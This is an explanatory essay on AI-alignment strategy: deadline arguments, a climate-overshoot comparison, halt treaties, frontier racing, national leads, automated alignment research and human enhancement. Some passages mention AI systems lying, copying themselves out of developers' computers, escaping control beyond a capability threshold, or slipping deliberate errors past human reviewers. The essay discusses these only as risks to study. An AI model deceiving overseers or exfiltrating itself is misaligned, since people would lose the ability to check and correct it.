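For years, exceeding 1.5°C meant failing to meet the limit, but it can now mean meeting it late. In an overshoot, warming passes the limit for some decades and then falls back because people remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit.

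According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), UNEP's October 2026 report says the task now is to keep the overshoot of 1.5°C small and return to that level by the end of the century. Even in the best case, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century. To achieve that, countries would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035. Their current pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent.

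The 1.5°C limit now has two deadlines, the year when warming first passes it and the year when warming has to be back down to it. Asayama and colleagues had predicted that governments would find the later deadline attractive because it lets them avoid appearing to fail. Imperial College London's *Shifting the focus of climate-change strategies may benefit younger generations* describes a related criticism from Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist there, that a strategy aimed only at 2100 can allow dangerous warming in the next few decades and leave later generations to remove the carbon.

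Lowering the temperature by 0.2 to 0.3°C would mean removing about 440 to 670 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than people emit, at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. That is 11 to 16 years of present emissions. Cutting methane emissions could provide part of the cooling. But Forster and colleagues warn that when the amounts are large, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide may not fully undo the warming from emitting one.

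Bringing the temperature back down also wouldn't undo all the damage. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* for its 2023 synthesis report says that an overshoot would irreversibly harm some polar, mountain and coastal ecosystems. Sea level would take centuries to millennia to fall.

### Carbon and capability

The date for dangerous AI also depends on what people do, which is the assumption behind pacing. Carbon emissions add up, so anyone who emits less delays the climate date slightly. If countries responsible for a tenth of emissions stopped emitting, the budget of 130 billion tonnes would last 3.4 years instead of 3.1. By contrast, an AI developer that stops alone delays the capability deadline only if it is in the lead.

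The carbon calculation also has no real counterpart for AI. To work out how many years are left before the capability deadline, someone would have to divide the distance to the threshold by the speed of progress. Researchers can measure progress on particular tests, but they have no agreed unit for measuring the distance to the threshold and don't know where the threshold is.

Climate scientists are very uncertain too. Their budgets for limiting warming to 1.5°C range from 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for an 83 percent chance of success to 340 billion for a 17 percent chance. But they agree on what they are counting, and they can explain why this year's figure differs from last year's. Someone who changes a forecast for dangerous AI from 2030 to 2035 usually cannot explain the change in the same way.

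Being late also has different consequences. Climate harm grows gradually as warming increases, so people who miss 1.5°C still have good reason to aim for 1.6°C rather than 1.7°C. If premise 4 is true, nobody would be able to bring a misaligned AI beyond the threshold back under control, so fatalism after that deadline would be justified. The weak form of the argument is closer to the climate case, because late safety work may lose only part of its value.

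A false alarm may make people more likely to dismiss later warnings about AI than about climate change. Between one climate deadline and the next, anyone can look up the temperature and see that it has risen. If people predict dangerous AI for a certain year and nothing happens, the public has no such measurement, and a threshold two years away may look the same as one that does not exist.

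## Why do people who accept the argument choose opposite strategies?

Some people who accept the deadline argument want governments to stop AI development. Others run companies building the most capable AI in the world. Both groups agree that alignment must be solved before AI reaches the capability threshold, but they can still disagree about whether to postpone the threshold, speed up alignment research or make sure that a careful developer gets there first. Each choice depends on assumptions beyond the argument's four premises.

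In the running example, alignment needs ten more years of work at the present pace and the threshold is six years away. The strategies differ in which of these numbers they try to change.

### Halt until alignment is solved

A halt would change the six-year timeline, and researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty to impose one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and open to every other country. At first the two governments would be the only members of its executive council, and each would have a veto.

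The draft would ban AI training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, countries would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared buildings open to inspection. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest exempt from this rule, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24.

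The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think the limit on computation would fail without this ban. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 243 times as many operations today, and eventually home computers would be powerful enough to train dangerous AI.

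If a country broke the rules, the others could impose sanctions, sabotage its AI projects with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, destroy its AI hardware by military force. Members would promise not to retaliate against such an attack.

Unlike MIRI's public call for a halt, the draft suggests some conditions for ending the halt, including an alignment field with years of successes and a consensus that its methods work. The council can act only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place.

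The strategy assumes that governments can bind their rivals, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before somebody else did. They admit that the political will for a worldwide agreement doesn't exist. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* (2026) says that American laboratories and authorities are at odds, as are the United States and China.

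In *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls by world leaders at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, but said the situation needed practical solutions. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls on governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, points out that every treaty is vulnerable to cheating, because a country that secretly built an aligned superintelligence would gain an enormous advantage. Manheim wants countries to agree publicly that a country that cheats should lose more than it gained. But the winner might be too powerful to punish, so Manheim also addresses the agreement to the future superintelligence, which could learn from the agreement how to make amends for the cheating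 that created it. This would help only if the system cared about such an agreement.

A halt could also slow alignment research by depriving researchers of better models to study. Suppose a five-year halt starts today and halves their pace. They would do two and a half years' worth of work during the halt and six more between its end and the threshold, a year and a half short of the ten they need. A halt of decades would give them enough time even at half speed.

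### Build at the frontier

Anthropic was founded on the opposite bet, that a careful company can do more good by building powerful AI than by staying out. Amodei calls this strategy a "Race to the Top", meaning that a company shows responsible practices are possible and uses competition to spread them. He doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Other companies can copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Anthropic also tries to influence them through hiring. When someone joins because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

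Amodei acknowledges that the strategy pulls in two directions, since a leading company has more influence on the others but its lead also speeds up the whole field. Suppose Anthropic's presence at the frontier brings the threshold forward from year six to year five. The company would have to raise the pace of everyone's alignment work by 20 percent just to make up for the lost year. The field would still have to double its original pace to finish ten years' work by year five.

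Nobody has measured either effect. Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, and a White House accord on superintelligence has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. This fits Amodei's theory but doesn't show that Anthropic's example led to the recommendation. A harder test is whether rivals will copy practices that reduce their lead, such as the 14-day wait before using a new model for research.

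Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026. The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) reports him saying that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes his accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised Coxon could be so certain after six weeks in the job, but Coxon had spent three years training models at the two companies.

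Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But if it stopped alone, it would lose its influence over other developers and delay reaching the capability threshold by no more than its short lead over them.

### Win a lead and spend it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, wants the United States to build a comfortable lead over China in AI. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence will give whoever controls it a decisive military advantage, and that such a lead would allow extra months of safety work at the most dangerous stage.

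Aschenbrenner had argued a year earlier, in *Want to win the AGI race?*, that a country has to solve alignment in order to win. He reasons that society would never allow a company to deploy a system that many experts gave a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity. He compares the public's likely reaction to early 2020, when Americans went from ignoring Covid to locking down within weeks. A developer without a convincing solution to alignment might therefore have a finished system that it couldn't use. So far the reaction has been milder. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted about two weeks each.

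In the running example, suppose the leader reaches the edge of the threshold in year five, with its nearest rival two years behind. The leader then has two years to finish five years' worth of alignment work, so it succeeds only if the work goes at least 2.5 times as fast as usual. With the real American lead of perhaps four to eight months, the work would have to go 7.5 to 15 times as fast.

The leader also has to stop racing, but if it fears its rivals enough to race for five years, it may not trust its estimate of their progress enough to wait for two years.

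In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is bad even for the likely winner. They begin with the usual case for racing, which treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, and then revise the scores. The table shows what one country gets:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

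With the original scores, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a mutual race because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and solving alignment would address only one of them. For example, a rival that expected to be dominated might start a war even if the leader's AI was perfectly aligned. They also lower the score for racing alone because a small lead may not bring dominance, especially if the rival can steal the leader's model.

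They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on the revised scores it is still never worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, both choices score 3, and if the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. Their case therefore also depends on the claim that one country's racing makes its rival more likely to race.

Let a be the chance that the rival races if the country holds back, and b the chance if the country races. Holding back is worth 3(1 − a) on average and racing is worth 3 − 2b, so holding back is better when

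a < 2b/3.

Restraint has to reduce the chance of a rival race by more than a third, for instance from 90 percent to below 60. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the scores only as a ranking, so the exact fraction means little. But the result shows that the two sides need to settle how much one country's restraint affects the other's behavior. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought no real race had begun, partly because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI. They warned that talk of an inevitable race could start one.

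### Let AI do the research

Automating alignment research is meant to get the ten years of work done sooner. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would try to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

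The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then use many copies of it to work out how to align more capable systems, rather than try to align a superintelligence directly. To make this first AI trustworthy, the team would use other AI systems to help people judge work too difficult to check unaided. It would also search automatically for bad behavior and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

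Leike told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that he wanted AI to do 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks in alignment research. If AI does a share s of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes

1/(1 − s)

times as fast. Automating 90 percent of the work makes it 10 times as fast, 99 percent makes it 100 times as fast and 99.9 percent makes it 1,000 times as fast.

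The running example needs much less than this. If researchers work at normal speed for four years, six years' worth of work remains. Tripling their speed from then on would let them finish in year six, just in time, and by the formula AI would have to take over only two thirds of the work. This fails if capabilities research also triples in speed, because the threshold would then arrive eight months after year four.

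Leike thought automated researchers would help alignment more than capabilities, because far fewer people worked on alignment. This is true if both fields receive the same number of automated researchers. A thousand of them, each as productive as a person, would make a field of 100 people 11 times as large and a field of 10,000 only 1.1 times as large. If companies divide them in proportion to existing staff, both fields grow by the same factor.

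Filan raised the more basic problem that an AI system able to do good alignment research might already be dangerous, because the work requires creativity, planning ahead and an understanding of how AI systems deceive people. If developers could make such a system safe, they might have already solved most of the problem they were building it to solve.

Leike replied that the order in which AI acquires these abilities is an empirical question. Developers can measure how good a model is at lying or at copying itself out of the company's computers, and compare this with how useful it is for research. They could also give it small, separate tasks that don't require it to have long-term goals. This would make it less capable, but a research model, unlike a commercial chatbot, would not have to compete with other products.

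Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that early AI systems may be too weak to solve the alignment of superintelligence quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to use. Using AI systems for this work also requires them to be either aligned or usable despite being misaligned, and the researchers think both are unlikely. They accept that the plan might work if companies were much more careful than they are today, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

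OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, less than a year after announcing it. *Against racing to AGI* cites a Fortune report that the company never provided the promised computing power.

Companies kept pursuing the idea after the team ended. Leike moved to Anthropic, and Scher and colleagues describe automating alignment research as a key focus of its Alignment Science team. Google DeepMind's published approach to safety also relies on future AI to improve human oversight. By 2026, people were also discussing complete handoffs like the one Greenblatt describes. Lifland still calls the companies' plans "nebulous". At the end of 2026, OpenAI's original target of mid-2027 was about six months away.

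### Start early

Some people think reaching powerful AI sooner could be safer. Sam Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early start and a slow takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning in more detail, without fully accepting it. It grants that a late start with a slow takeoff would be safer still, but argues that a late start makes a slow takeoff less likely. By then, more companies would be competing, they might be less cautious, and more unused computing power might have built up. If developers instead used computing power as it became available, they could avoid a sudden jump and get a longer takeoff. During takeoff, researchers would have powerful systems to study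 and governments would have something definite to regulate.

Suppose that the six years now consist of four ordinary years and two years of takeoff. An earlier start would give two ordinary years and three years of takeoff. If each year of takeoff is worth v ordinary years of alignment research, the present course provides

4 + 2v

years' worth of work and the early start provides

2 + 3v.

The early start is better if v is greater than 2. If v is 3, researchers finish the ten years' work either way, but the early start leaves them a year's worth of work to spare. One reader of the post put v at 10.

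However, starting early helps only if it makes takeoff longer. If takeoff still lasts two years, starting early just loses two years of research. Another reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Critics also noted in 2024 that Altman was trying to raise money for a vast expansion of chip production, which would make sudden jumps in capability more likely.

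Part of the original case is out of date. The post describes all the leading laboratories as Western, which was supposed to make coordination easier. Chinese companies are now only months behind the American leaders, so there is less opportunity for such coordination.

A third reader defended acceleration by imagining two equally likely worlds. In one, alignment is very hard and takeoff is fast, so the chance of survival is 1 percent if companies hold back and zero if they accelerate. In the other, alignment is merely tricky and overhang matters a lot, so accelerating raises the chance from 5 percent to 50. Averaged over both worlds, the chance of survival is 25 percent if companies accelerate and 3 percent if they hold back.

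The comparison depends almost entirely on the assumption that caution hardly helps in the hard world. If holding back gave a 50 percent chance there, for instance because governments had time to agree on a halt, its average chance would be 27.5 percent and it would be the better policy.

### Raise human intelligence first

According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky and Soares thought people should not try to align superintelligence at their present level of ability. They would rather make people much smarter first, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people. One reader of the early-start post also called for brain emulation or brain-computer implants, because without them society might be unable to adapt even to a slow takeoff.

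This strategy is far too slow to work without a halt. Suppose that enhanced researchers start in 25 years and work five times as fast as today's. They would need two years to do the ten years' work, and would finish 19 years after the threshold in the running example. If a halt did hold, ordinary researchers would finish the work long before the enhanced ones started.

Enhancement makes sense only if alignment is much harder than this. If alignment needs 200 years of work at the present pace, ordinary researchers would do 25 years' worth before enhanced researchers took over and did the remaining 175 years' worth in 35, for a total of 60 years. Enhancement therefore fits naturally with MIRI's treaty, but it would be a strange choice for anyone who expects alignment to take a decade.

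Smarter people could also build dangerous AI sooner, or have aims that others don't share. They would at least start with human brains and upbringings, so other people would have some experience of judging what they want. But nobody has tried enhancement on anything like this scale, and copied minds running on computers would raise some of the same control problems as AI.

### What the choice depends on

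| Strategy | What it changes | What it assumes | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt by treaty (Scher and colleagues) | The date of the threshold | Governments can monitor chips and research for as long as alignment takes | Countries make dangerous progress in secret or on small clusters |
| Build at the frontier (Amodei) | How carefully every company works | Good practices spread enough to outweigh the faster race | Rivals copy only the cheap practices |
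| Win a lead and spend it (Aschenbrenner) | Who arrives first, and what they do next | The lead is long and safe from theft, and the leader stops | Rivals catch up within months, or the leader carries on |
| Automate alignment research (Leike) | The pace of alignment work | AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous, and people can check its work | Deliberately planted errors get past the checks |
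| Start early (Altman) | How long takeoff lasts | Moving sooner prevents a jump later | Capabilities jump anyway |
| Raise human intelligence (Yudkowsky and Soares) | How able the researchers are | Alignment is too hard for people today, and a halt can last for decades | Ordinary researchers solve alignment, or enhanced ones do no better |

People who choose different strategies often agree about what success would look like. MIRI's draft lists consensus on alignment methods as one possible condition for lifting the halt. OpenAI's Superalignment team considered the problem solved only if it could convince the machine learning and safety communities that it was solved. Aschenbrenner wants a solution clear enough that people broadly agree the system is safe. Most of the disagreement about how to get there comes from four questions.

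The choice of strategy depends partly on how hard people think alignment is. In the running example, where alignment needs ten years of work, a modest improvement is enough for almost any strategy to succeed. If it needs 30 years of work, automation from year four has to make research 13 times as fast instead of three, the leader needs each year of its two-year lead to be worth 12.5 ordinary ones, and a treaty has to hold for 24 years instead of four. Every strategy becomes harder, but a treaty that can last for decades leaves more room for a bad estimate than a lead of fixed length does.

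People who accept the argument choose opposite strategies partly because they disagree about whether rivals would keep an agreement. Someone who thinks China would cheat on any treaty has little reason to prefer one to trying to stay ahead, while the risks of a race make little sense to someone who thinks verification would work. This disagreement is separate from how hard alignment is, so two people who both consider alignment very hard may still disagree completely about policy.

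The choice of strategy depends partly on whether alignment research becomes more valuable as systems get closer to being dangerous. If a year of work on nearly dangerous systems is worth ten years of work today, a halt that starts now delays the most useful research, and even a short pause near the deadline is valuable. If most of the work needs a long series of new ideas, as Soares thinks, more time now is better. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much more late research is worth, and it may vary by kind of research.

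People who accept the argument disagree about whether AI helpers can be trusted. Optimists think evaluating alignment research is much easier than doing it, so people could check the work of an AI whose motives they doubt. A reader of the early-start post objected that once AI is smarter than people, people can test it only with questions they can't answer themselves. Before developers rely on such checks, they can test them by planting subtle errors in research and counting how many the reviewers find. The results would be less informative about an AI that could invent errors no human would think of.

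### How one strategy can spoil another

Most organizations combine some of these strategies. Jurkovic expects superintelligence as early as 2028 and wants aggressive pacing or a pause within a year, but also wants some researchers to work on aligning the first automated researchers in case there is no pause. Sometimes, though, one group's plan damages another's.

MIRI's treaty would stop development before AI could automate AI research, so it would also keep alignment researchers from getting the AI helpers that Leike wanted. If the treaty collapsed after some years, developers might have a large overhang and no experience with systems near the threshold, which is what supporters of an early start fear most. An early start, however, leaves governments less time to negotiate a treaty.

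A race for a national lead makes it harder to persuade the other country that restraint is sincere. It could also undermine Amodei's race-to-the-top strategy, which relies on companies publishing their alignment methods. Aschenbrenner points out that companies may keep these methods secret if alignment becomes a decisive commercial advantage.

Lifland tries to deal with these conflicts by putting the strategies in sequence. American companies would pause early, to give the United States time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, the companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. The pause would use up part of the American lead, and that loss would matter more if the negotiations failed.

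Trying the strategies in the opposite order would be harder. Scher and colleagues explain that a treaty signed today could focus on preventing new training runs. Once somebody has trained an AI that can do AI research by itself, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use existing models, which is more intrusive and might be impossible.
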